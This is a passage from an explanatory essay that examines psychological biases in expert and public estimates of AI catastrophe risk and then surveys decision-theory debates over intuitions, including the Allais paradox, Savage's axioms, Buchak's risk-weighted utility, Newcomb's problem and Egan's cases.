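Hertwig and colleagues compare parents, who may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination, with a doctor who has vaccinated many children and perhaps never seen one. Similarly, an engineer who has used AI systems every day for ten years without a disaster may give the possibility of disaster less weight than someone who has only read about it. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI engineers. Their experiment also measured how much a rare event influenced people's choices, not how likely they thought it was, so an engineer could make the same probability estimate as everyone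 else and still be less careful.

### Do detailed stories make people too worried?

The other half of the experiment applies to people who are worried about AI. According to prospect theory, the leading psychological account of choice under risk, people who read a description of a small probability act as though it were larger. Almost everyone knows of AI catastrophe only from descriptions, which often include a probability, such as the 5% or 10% reported in surveys of researchers. Readers may therefore give that probability more weight than it deserves. This too is a prediction from experiments with small sums of money, and nobody appears to have measured it for AI risk. Coleman and colleagues' participants didn't act as though a 5% chance of extinction outweighed everything else.

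Detail can mislead people as well. Each detail added to a prediction makes it less likely to be entirely correct, but often makes it sound more believable. Judging the more detailed prediction to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. In an example Yudkowsky gives, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended, and gave significantly higher estimates, although this could not happen unless relations were suspended.

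AI researchers have given answers that fit this pattern. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. It asked others how likely humans' *inability to control* advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The second possibility is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. But the median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second. AI Impacts thought the difference might be due to chance, since different people had answered each question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got the same medians from much larger groups. The averages were 16.2% and 19.4%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

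This is probably the best evidence of a specific bias in experts' judgments of AI risk, but it doesn't show that they are too worried. Mentioning loss of control may have led some researchers to exaggerate the danger. It may also have reminded others of a danger they overlooked when answering the general question, in which case the 5% is too low.

Reassuring stories can also be too detailed. Suppose humanity will be safe only if seven things go right, and each independently has a 90% chance. The chance that all seven go right is only 48%, but people tend to guess higher. They also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. A skeptic who is confident that governments will notice the danger, agree on a response and enforce it could be making the same mistake as someone who believes a detailed story of doom.

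Numbers that people have just seen can influence their answers too. In a classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Their median guess was 25% if the wheel had stopped at a low number and 45% if it had stopped at a high one. Something similar happened in a survey about AI risk cited by Grace and colleagues, in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. If the typical person's answer can change that much, we shouldn't give much weight to whether it was originally 2% or 5%. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but their answers also depend on the wording.

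Yudkowsky, who is very worried about AI, also warns against using fiction as evidence. He complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as though they were documentaries. People know the films are invented, but they may still recall a machine uprising as something that has happened before. This could raise their estimates of the risk, while films in which the heroes save the world could lower them. Fiction may also make some people dismiss the subject as fantasy. These effects could be large or trivial, and asking people about AI risk before and after they watch a film would be a fairly easy way to find out.

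### Who becomes an expert?

People who find AI-risk arguments convincing are much more likely to work on AI risk, so agreement within the field is weaker evidence for the arguments than it seems. Suppose that 10,000 computer scientists consider the arguments, and that half of those who are convinced enter the field, along with one in a thousand of the others. If the arguments are bad and convince only 2% of the scientists, the field will have about 110 members, 91% of them convinced. If the arguments are good and convince 40%, it will have about 2,000 members, nearly all of them convinced. A poll of the field would give similar results in both cases, while a poll of all 10,000 scientists would find 2% convinced in the first case and 40% in the second.

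This undermines Yampolskiy's appeal to a broad consensus in the AI safety community. He dismisses many skeptical AI researchers as the wrong experts, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety. That may be true, but counting only safety researchers as experts excludes most people who looked at the arguments and were not impressed.

People in this field differ from everyone else in their values as well as their estimates. Schubert and colleagues surveyed 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who saw the original version of the questions and ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 86% regarded extinction as uniquely bad, compared with about a fifth of the general public. They may have chosen the cause because they already held this view, or they may have adopted it afterward.

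Selection also affects the other side. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to spend her career making it more capable, unless she hopes to make it safer from the inside. AI researchers as a whole may therefore be less worried than equally knowledgeable people who chose other work. Grace and colleagues at least kept their survey invitations vague, so that people's views on the subject wouldn't affect whether they took part. Participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, but as with Field's correlation between knowledge and concern, they may have thought more about it because they were already worried.

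### Do money and careers decide what people believe?

Yampolskiy argues that people whose salary, reputation and stock options depend on AI development will find it hard to accept that AI is dangerous. He compares them to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also reports that senior researchers got in touch about a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they worried about its effect on research funding. Their worry doesn't show that money changed what they believed about the risk.

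People who are worried about AI have interests too. Researchers and campaigners at AI safety organizations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and some also have books to sell. An AI safety researcher who decided the risk was negligible could lose her job, her standing and many of her friends. The interests of AI companies are less clear. Talk of extinction invites regulation, but it may also increase the investment and hype that critics complain about.

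Despite these accusations, there seems to be no good study of whether money affects estimates of AI risk. Researchers could ask the same people for estimates before and after they join or leave an AI company, or compare employees who own a lot of stock with similar colleagues who own little. But employees who become worried may sell their stock, so a difference between the two groups would not prove that owning stock had changed their estimates.

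Non-financial interests may also bias people. Yampolskiy quotes the suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth, which could lead them to reject the idea. Liking a technology can also affect judgments of its risks. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which information only about the benefits of something such as nuclear power made people think it less dangerous. AI researchers don't seem to have a strong form of this bias. In the 2023 survey, nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

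Knowing more about a subject doesn't protect people much against motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky cites a study by Taber and Lodge in which students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and their views were more extreme after reading both sides. The students who knew the most about politics were the most prone to this, probably because they could think of more objections. In the 2023 debate between skeptical and concerned forecasters, the gap between the two groups narrowed slightly instead of widening. But motivated reasoning may still have kept them from moving further.

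### When does the cause of a belief count against it?

Even if worry about AI came largely from watching films, AI might still be dangerous. Yudkowsky makes this point with the example of a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilization. A critic could call the novel hysterical and be right that its author fears modern technology, but she would have to study astronomy to find out how often asteroids hit the Earth. Yudkowsky advises finding an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing a bias, because someone who knows many biases can find one behind any conclusion she dislikes.

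The cause of a belief matters when it would have produced the belief even if the belief were false. If a father would insist that his son is innocent of a crime even if the son were guilty, his confidence is not evidence of innocence or of guilt. The jury should disregard it and decide on the other evidence, such as the fingerprints and the alibi.

Most biases are weaker than a father's love, so they reduce the value of an opinion without removing it. Imagine an engineer at an AI company who would call a new system safe 95% of the time if it was safe, and 80% of the time if it was dangerous. You start with a 10% chance that it is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. If she calls it safe, the odds become

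(1/9) × (0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.094

or a probability of about 8.6%. Her reassurance has barely changed anything. But if she calls it dangerous, the odds become

(1/9) × (0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.44

or about 31%. A warning from someone with a reason to stay silent is strong evidence. For the same reason, a safety researcher who says that the danger is smaller than she used to think deserves more attention than one who says that it is still enormous.

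The same test applies to a person's own intuitions. A skeptic may feel sure that humanity will be fine because it always has been. Since nobody has built superintelligent AI yet, she would feel this today whether or not it would be dangerous, so the feeling should count for very little. A worried person whose dread comes from films should discount it too. Discounting a feeling doesn't show that the opposite is true, so both should turn to their other evidence. A skeptic may have a great deal of it, such as the record of failed predictions of disaster.

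Arguments are harder to discount than feelings, because a valid argument is valid no matter who makes it or why. But bias affects which arguments people look for. If a company pays someone to find reasons why AI is safe and she finds ten good ones, we learn little from the number, because we don't know how many she would have found on the other side. A listener who can check every step of an argument needs to worry less about this. Most people can't do that for predictions about superintelligence, so they have to judge them partly by who looked for the arguments and what that person hoped to find.

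## What authority do intuitions have in decision theory?

People can discount an intuition once they know a bias produced it, but many intuitions have no known bias behind them. Decision theorists, who study how to choose rationally, often argue about such intuitions because their rules sometimes forbid choices that seem sensible. Their best-known dispute began at a conference in Paris in May 1952.

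### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais asked people to make two choices. He used millions of francs, but a version in dollars is easier to follow. The first choice is between

- **A:** $1 million for certain;
- **B:** a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between

- **C:** an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing;
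- **D:** a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. In the first choice, A guarantees them a fortune, and they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. In the second, they will probably get nothing whichever option they pick, so they try for the larger prize.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, does not allow this combination. Under the theory, a person should choose the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability, where utility is a number representing how much she values an outcome. Utility need not be proportional to money, so someone who values her first million far more than the next four can rationally choose A, even though B pays $1.39 million on average. Choosing D can also be rational, but not for someone who chooses A.

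To see why, write *u*(5), *u*(1) and *u*(0) for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Choosing A means that

*u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.01 *u*(0)

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0)

Choosing D means that

0.10 *u*(5) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1) + 0.89 *u*(0)

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) leaves

0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1)

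This is the exact opposite of the first result, so no utilities fit both choices, however cautious or greedy the person is.

*The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) reviews how often people violate the theory in this way. The rate was 46% in a questionnaire that Allais sent out in 1952, and it ranged from 27% to 61% in five studies from the 1960s and 1970s. Most people who violated the theory chose A and D rather than B and C, whereas careless answers would have produced the two combinations more evenly. But the pattern depends on the wording and the numbers. According to research quoted in *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022), it is likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and tends to reverse when the risky gambles divide the probability equally between the best and worst outcomes.

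### Which rule do these choices break?

The case for expected utility rests on a few axioms, general rules that a rational person's preferences should obey. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the first such set in the 1940s. In a later version that Mongin sets out, preferences must be complete (for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, she prefers *x* to *z*). They must also satisfy continuity, which is a technical condition, and independence, which means that if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both in the same proportion doesn't change that preference. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all these axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility.

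Allais's choices conflict with independence. Imagine a ticket that gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A person who chooses B over A is swapping an 11% chance of $1 million for an 11% chance of this ticket. A person who chooses D over C is making the same swap. The remaining 89% brings $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, but it is the same for both options within each choice. By independence it shouldn't matter. (Independence also plays a part in arguments that a minute chance of a vast prize can outweigh a modest good for certain.)

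### Savage changes his mind

The American statistician Leonard Savage came to Paris to present his own axioms for expected utility. During a lunch break Allais showed him the two choices, and Savage chose A and D. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reconstruct what he did next.

Savage had broken one of his own axioms, and he found this unsettling. He thought that someone in his position had to decide by reflection whether to keep the first impression or accept what the theory implied. So he imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and redrew the gambles as a table. With the prizes used above, it looks like this:

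| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

If any ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. He decided that he would not give up a sure fortune for ten chances in eleven of a fortune five times as large, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He still felt drawn to his original choices, but he wrote that in reversing the second one he had "corrected an error".

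Savage's reasoning used what he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage said he knew of hardly any other decision principle that people accept so readily.

When Savage looked at the table, ignoring tickets 12 to 100 seemed right to him. As Dietrich and colleagues point out, he did not start from the premise that rationality required him to obey his axioms. He had two intuitions, one about the gambles and one about irrelevant tickets, and he trusted the second, so he was not simply overruling an intuition with a theory.

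Allais gave only probabilities, but the table also has C and D win on overlapping tickets. If C won on tickets 1 to 11 and D on tickets 12 to 21, the probabilities would be the same but the parallel with A and B would disappear. Savage's argument therefore needs the further assumption that only the probabilities matter, not which tickets carry the prizes. Most people, including Allais, would accept this assumption.

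### Why Allais blamed the theory

Mongin shows that Allais was concerned with how a rational person chooses, although psychologists often treat the Allais choices as proof that real people don't follow expected utility theory. Allais claimed that very prudent people would choose A and D. He reasoned that if the people we have most reason to consider rational reject a rule after thinking about it, rationality can't consist in obeying that rule. In *A Million for Sure*, Szpiro quotes Allais as saying that many people accept independence "because they do not realize all the implications".

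Allais's side also has an answer to Savage's table. Certainty is a property of a whole gamble, so looking at one ticket at a time misses it. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A and B, but they are part of a guarantee only under A. Someone who values the guarantee will therefore reject the instruction to ignore them. Savage's supporters can reply that only one ticket will come up. If it is ticket 7, the prizes on the other 99 will never exist, so it is hard to see why they should affect what ticket 7 is worth. Much of the dispute is about whether the prizes on undrawn tickets should matter, and the algebra does not settle that.

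### Can a better description remove the conflict?

HET Website's *The Early Debates* gives an example in which independence looks wrong. Suppose you would rather win a trip to Paris than one to London. Now suppose there is a lottery for each trip, with an 80% chance of the trip and a 20% chance of a ticket to a movie set in Paris. By independence, you should still prefer the Paris lottery. But if you chose it and won the movie ticket, you might spend the film upset about missing the trip, so you might prefer the London lottery.

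The philosopher John Broome's work suggests that independence is sound here. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he argues that outcomes should count as different when it is rational to prefer one to the other. Watching the movie after narrowly missing Paris is then a different outcome from watching it after missing London. Similarly, getting nothing after turning down a certain million might be worse than simply getting nothing. If so, the last term in the first Allais inequality needs a lower utility than *u*(0), and the contradiction disappears.

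The disappointment may have to be severe, though. Suppose that getting nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2. A person with these values prefers D to C, because D has an expected utility of 0.12 and C has 0.11. For her to prefer A to B as well, getting nothing after turning down the million would need a utility below −1, which means the disappointment would have to be worse for her than a million dollars is good.

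The theory also risks becoming empty. If people may describe outcomes however they like, any choices can be made consistent with independence. Broome's condition prevents this by allowing only differences that justify a preference, but judging which differences do so again depends partly on intuition. Someone who chooses A and D but says she would feel no regret cannot use Broome's method to reconcile her choices with independence.

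### Buchak's theory

A review of philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three ways to respond to the Allais paradox: reject expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. Buchak rejects the theory because she thinks a rational person may care about the spread of a gamble's possible results and may give extra weight to the worst of them.

To calculate the value of a gamble in her theory, order its outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Start with the worst, since the person will get at least that. Then add each improvement, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well:

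REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃ + … + *p*ₙ)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

In risk-weighted expected utility (REU), the function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that *r*(*p*) = *p* gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives a 50% chance of an improvement only a quarter of the weight of a certain improvement.

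Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, use the utilities from Buchak's model, which are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the value of B is

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

which is slightly less than the 1 of a certain million. The full results are:

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
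| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

The right-hand column favors A and D, as Allais wanted.

Thoma and Weisberg object that this success depends on looking at the gambles in isolation. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because the winner still faces all the other risks in the rest of her life. They find that when the rest of life is included in one natural way, Buchak's model implies a preference for more risk instead of less.

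A simplified example shows how the certainty of A can lose its importance. Suppose the rest of a woman's life will add between 0 and 10 to her utility, with every amount equally likely, whichever gamble she chooses. With the same *r*, A is now worth about 4.33 and B about 4.41, so she should choose B. Although A still guarantees her the million, her total utility is now uncertain. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends the theory against Thoma and Weisberg. If Thoma and Weisberg are right, though, the theory fits the intuition it was designed to fit only when people leave most of their lives out of the calculation.

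### Adjusting rules and judgments to each other

Savage gave up a judgment about a case to save a rule, and Buchak did the reverse. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that people can reasonably do either. In his view, we justify rules of inference by their fit with the inferences we accept, and particular inferences by their fit with the rules. When the two conflict, we change whichever we are more willing to give up. John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named the result reflective equilibrium.

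This is a fair description of what Savage said he was doing, but it leaves open whether he reached the right result. He and Allais could each keep adjusting until their own beliefs were consistent and still disagree with each other. Consistent beliefs can also be false. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that someone might accept both the gambler's fallacy (the idea that a coin is due to land heads after several tails) and the bets that follow from it, without any conflict.

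Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, gives more definite advice about when to keep the rule. His main example comes from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. But suppose you look at a clock that shows three o'clock, and the time is right only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and justified, yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge. Most philosophers took cases like this, called Gettier cases after Edmund Gettier, to refute the definition.

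Weatherson thinks they may have given up too quickly. He would judge a theory by how few strong intuitions it contradicts, whether it has unacceptable theoretical consequences, whether its concepts matter for other theories, and how simple it is. A theory that contradicts strong intuitions might still do best overall, particularly if someone can explain why those intuitions are wrong. People once classified whales as fish because whales live in the sea, but they changed their minds partly because a classification based on deeper similarities worked better.

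Weatherson also uses prospect theory to show what can go wrong when a theory follows intuitions too closely. Prospect theory describes how people actually choose, and it matches more intuitions about particular choices than expected utility theory does. But if someone used it to define a *good* decision, the right choice would depend on which outcome people treated as the neutral starting point, and could change when the same situation was described differently. Its inventors never intended it as an account of good decisions, and Weatherson thinks this arbitrariness would rule it out as one.

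The intuition in the Allais case could plausibly come from a mistake. In both choices, the riskier option lowers the chance of winning something by one percentage point, from 100% to 99% in the first and from 11% to 10% in the second. People may notice the first drop and overlook the second. This explanation counts somewhat in favor of Savage, but Buchak would agree that people treat the two drops differently and say that they are right to.

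Weatherson has not persuaded most of his colleagues that knowledge is justified true belief. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* criticizes his defense of the theory, offers a new defense, and concludes that the theory is false. Still, the theory has more supporters than its reputation suggests. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 24% of the 1,025 who answered accepted it or leaned toward it.

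### Are general intuitions more reliable?

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, argues that some kinds of moral intuition deserve more trust than others. Skeptics object that moral intuitions come from evolution, culture, emotion and self-interest, and he accepts that many do. But he thinks these influences mostly affect judgments about concrete situations. They are less likely to distort abstract, formal intuitions, such as the idea that if one thing is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. In a shorter post, also called *Revisionary Intuitionism*, he compares skeptics who dismiss all intuitions to someone who notices that many beliefs are false and decides to believe nothing.

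In decision theory, this would favor Savage, because independence is a very formal principle. Emotion might easily explain why people prefer a guaranteed million, but less easily why they accept a rule about mixtures of gambles.

But formal intuitions have failed before. Weatherson mentions the logician Gottlob Frege's Axiom V, which seems obviously true. It implies that for any condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell asked about the collection of all collections that don't contain themselves, which would contain itself exactly when it doesn't. People made this mistake because they accepted an axiom covering an enormous range of cases after thinking of a few ordinary ones, not because they were biased. Allais made the same complaint about independence, though he needed his two preferences as well as the axiom to derive a contradiction, while Russell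 needed only the axiom.

### Newcomb's problem

The intuition about the gambles in the Allais case is widely shared, and the argument is over how much it should count, whereas intuitions about Newcomb's problem conflict with each other.

There are two boxes in front of you. The transparent one contains $1,000, and the opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box, or both. Yesterday a predictor that has been right about 99% of people predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both.

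Suppose you treat your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. The expected amounts are then

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

so you should take one box. This is evidential decision theory. But the money is already in the box or not, and nothing you do now can change that. If *m* is the chance that the million is there, taking one box brings *m* × $1,000,000, and taking both always brings $1,000 more. Causal decision theory considers only what your choice can bring about, so you should take both boxes. Savage's businessman would probably find this argument familiar, since he too had a better option whatever the unknown fact turned out to be.

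Those who take one box ask their opponents, "Why ain'cha rich?" *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, plays on this objection with a guide who explains that certain electrical outlets are safe for children and animals, and shock only experts in avoiding shocks. Those who take both boxes answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that they could no longer get the money by the time they chose.

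PhilPeople reports that of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question about Newcomb's problem, 31% favored one box, 39% favored two, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Decision theorists were less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis of the same survey, reports that 21% of the 48 who answered favored one box and 73% favored two. About three-quarters of the *Scientific American* readers who wrote in with their answers in 1974 chose one box.

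Decision theorists may choose two boxes more often because they understand the problem better, but the difference could also come from who becomes a decision theorist or from what their teachers thought. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that their survey's results are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

### Egan's cases

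Causal decision theory has its own counterexamples. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described a man named Paul who can press a button that will kill every psychopath. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure he isn't one, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose that leaving the button alone has a utility of 0, that pressing it and surviving has a utility of 1, and that pressing it and dying has a utility of −100. Paul thinks there is a 0.5% chance that he is a psychopath. Pressing the button can't turn him into one, so by the simplest version of causal decision theory its expected utility is

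0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−100) = 0.495

and he should press it. To most people this seems crazy. If he presses it, he will have excellent evidence that he is about to die.

In another of Egan's cases, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dangerous rival. She believes she is a good shot, but nearly everyone who decides to shoot has a brain lesion that causes both the decision and a miss, and missing would be disastrous for her. The causal calculation again favors shooting if she starts out confident that she has no lesion, but that recommendation seems wrong.

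| | Newcomb's problem | Paul's button |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | One box | Don't press |
| Causal decision theory (simplest version) | Two boxes | Press |
| The intuitions of many decision theorists | Two boxes | Don't press |

Someone with the intuitions in the last row must give up one of them or find another theory. Some defenders of causal decision theory, including James Joyce, argue that Paul should apply it differently. As he becomes inclined to press, he should raise his estimate of the probability that he is a psychopath. Once that estimate reaches 1/101, or about 1%, pressing and not pressing have the same expected utility, so the theory no longer gives him a reason to press.

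This reply shows how much people can revise before giving up a theory or an intuition. It keeps Paul's preferences and the idea that only effects matter, but changes the assumption that he should calculate once, using his initial beliefs. Critics can still object that the revised theory leaves him indifferent, when it seems plain that he shouldn't press.

### Do philosophers have steadier intuitions?

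In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether people who have spent years thinking about such cases judge them more reliably. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Participants morally rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to flip a switch and divert it to a track where it would kill one person, and the other was to push or drop a person into its path. Many philosophers think there is a moral difference between these actions, but whether there is one shouldn't depend on which action is presented first. Yet 24% of participants rated switching and pushing as morally equal when the switch came first, compared with 45% when pushing came first. Order affected philosophers about as much as everyone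 else. Philosophy professors who specialized in ethics were no less affected, with 26% rating the two actions equally when the switch came first and 56% when it came second.

Another test, closer to decision theory, involved risk. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One program saves 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Other participants read the same options described as deaths, so that 600 people would die under the first program. Among philosophers answering their first question of this kind, 32% chose the risky program when they read about people saved, and 79% when they read about people dying. Those who claimed expertise on this effect seemed no less prone to it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait before answering. These participants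 took nearly twice as long, but the effects were no smaller.

Some of these answers may be less irrational than they look. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which would make that program more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because experts should know that the numbers are exact. They did not test the Allais choices or Newcomb's problem, so intuitions about those cases might be more stable. But the study undermines the idea that training or careful thought is enough to make a judgment about a case trustworthy.

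The study also gives little support to people who would rather trust general principles. Among philosophers who had read the version in which the protagonist pushes the victim by hand, 22% later said that harming one person to help several is morally *better* when done face to face, compared with 32% of those who had read a version with a trapdoor. The version they read had influenced which principle they accepted. The order of the cases did not affect philosophers' principles, though it had in an earlier study by the same researchers.

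This makes Savage's change of mind look less secure. He chose D when he saw the probabilities and C when he saw a table of tickets, so his answer depended on how the choice was presented. He believed that the table showed him what mattered, but Allais could say that it hid the guarantee by splitting it up.

### Do these arguments rest on intuitions at all?

Some philosophers think this way of describing the debate is mistaken. Herman Cappelen, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, argued in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012) that philosophers don't use intuitions as evidence. When they write "intuitively", they are usually being cautious or marking a claim as a starting point, and they give reasons for it later. On this view, it would matter little that people's immediate reactions to a case depend on its wording, because philosophers' conclusions would rest on the reasons they give.

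*Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* discusses the claim that Gettier argued for his verdicts and did not simply appeal to how the cases seem. Its author doubts that this is true of Gettier and thinks it is plainly false of how the cases were used by later philosophers, who talk about "Gettier cases" and hardly ever about "Gettier's argument".

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson says he thinks people judge imaginary cases with the same abilities they use to judge what would happen if they dropped a glass, without any special faculty of intuition. He also objects to treating the fact that something seems true to us as our evidence. If someone in the stopped-clock case doesn't know the time, our evidence is that they don't know it, and it need not include any fact about our psychology.

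Cappelen's description fits much of the Allais dispute. Savage gave a reason for ignoring tickets 12 to 100, and the other side has a reason for considering them. But each reason depends on a claim about whether prizes on undrawn tickets can matter, and neither side has been able to derive its claim from anything the other accepts. Williamson would say that only one of these claims is a fact. He may be right, but someone who doesn't know which one it is still has to decide how far to trust her judgment.

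That judgment is hard to check independently. Weatherson discusses the philosopher Robert Cummins's point that people could test Galileo's telescope on distant mountains before trusting what it showed of the moon. Nobody can check intuitions about rational choice against the facts in that way. Ernest Sosa replied that we can't check perception as a whole from outside either, yet we still trust it. Weatherson answers that we can at least check sight against touch, and that it is hard to see how to divide intuitions so that one kind could test another.

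### What follows from a clash

Mizrahi argues that a counterexample never refutes a philosophical theory by itself, because it shows only that either the theory or some other assumption is false. One such assumption is that judging imaginary cases is a good way to discover the truth. In the Allais case, the candidates for rejection include independence, the preference for A, the preference for D, the description of the outcomes, and the assumption that a gamble whose prizes are other gambles is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. We have to give up at least one of these to be consistent, but logic doesn't determine which.

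When an axiom and an intuition conflict, rejecting either one requires a reason beyond its conflict with the other. The intuition might disappear under a fairer description or depend on an identifiable mistake. The axiom might have seemed obvious only because the person had never considered a case like this one. Savage and Allais each thought they had found such a reason. Both understood the algebra, so neither could attribute the other's answer to a failure to see the contradiction. Psychologists have also explained the axioms to people to see whether they then change their choices.

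## When people are shown that their choices break a rule of rationality, do they change them?

Savage changed one of his Allais choices when he saw that they broke his own independence axiom, while Allais blamed the axiom. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky suggested a way to judge between such responses. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, call it the understanding/acceptance principle: the better people understand a sound rule of rational choice, the more they tend to follow it. If this holds for independence, people who break the rule have probably not grasped it, just as some skeptics about AI risk may not have come across the arguments. If people understand independence and still break it, either they are being unreasonable or the rule does not bind them.

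Stanovich and West tested the principle by comparing people who differed in cognitive ability and in how much they tend to reflect, and by running experiments. Neither method is perfect, because clever people may like formal rules for reasons unrelated to whether the rules are correct, and an explanation can persuade people just by being fluent.

In *Normative and prescriptive implications of individual differences*, a reply to a later article by the same researchers, Baron (2001) objects that rules of rationality are justified by analysis, not agreement. Baron seems right about justification. But the analysis of independence ends with claims that one side finds obvious and the other denies, so the reactions of people who understand both sides are part of the little further evidence available. In *The understanding/acceptance principle*, Hardman (2001) doubts that the principle can help to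 choose between rival theories of rationality, and finds little evidence that anyone has applied it successfully.

### Arguments for and against Savage's axiom

The first major experiment came in 1968, when Kenneth MacCrimmon asked business executives to make choices and read arguments for and against five rules of decision theory. He then discussed the rules with them for about half an hour and let them change their answers. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most choices fitted the rules either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had unintentionally steered the executives, since it is awkward to keep an answer after an expert has explained what is wrong with it.

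Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people the Allais choices, with imaginary prizes. People who had broken Savage's axiom then read an argument for following it, and people who had followed it read an argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, few changed their answers (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*), and breaking the axiom remained the most common result.

In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky's participants read the arguments for and against the axiom before choosing. They rated the argument against it as more convincing, yet most of them made choices in the Allais problem that obeyed the axiom.

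A sample of 29 is tiny, but a later version of the first experiment had 147 participants, recruited through a German university, who chose between gambles for real money. At first, 87 of them respected the axiom and 60 broke it. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 to respect it. Allais's argument persuaded 31 of the 87 to choose as he did, and two others among the 87 began to break the axiom in the opposite way. In total, the number of people respecting the axiom fell by one, to 86.

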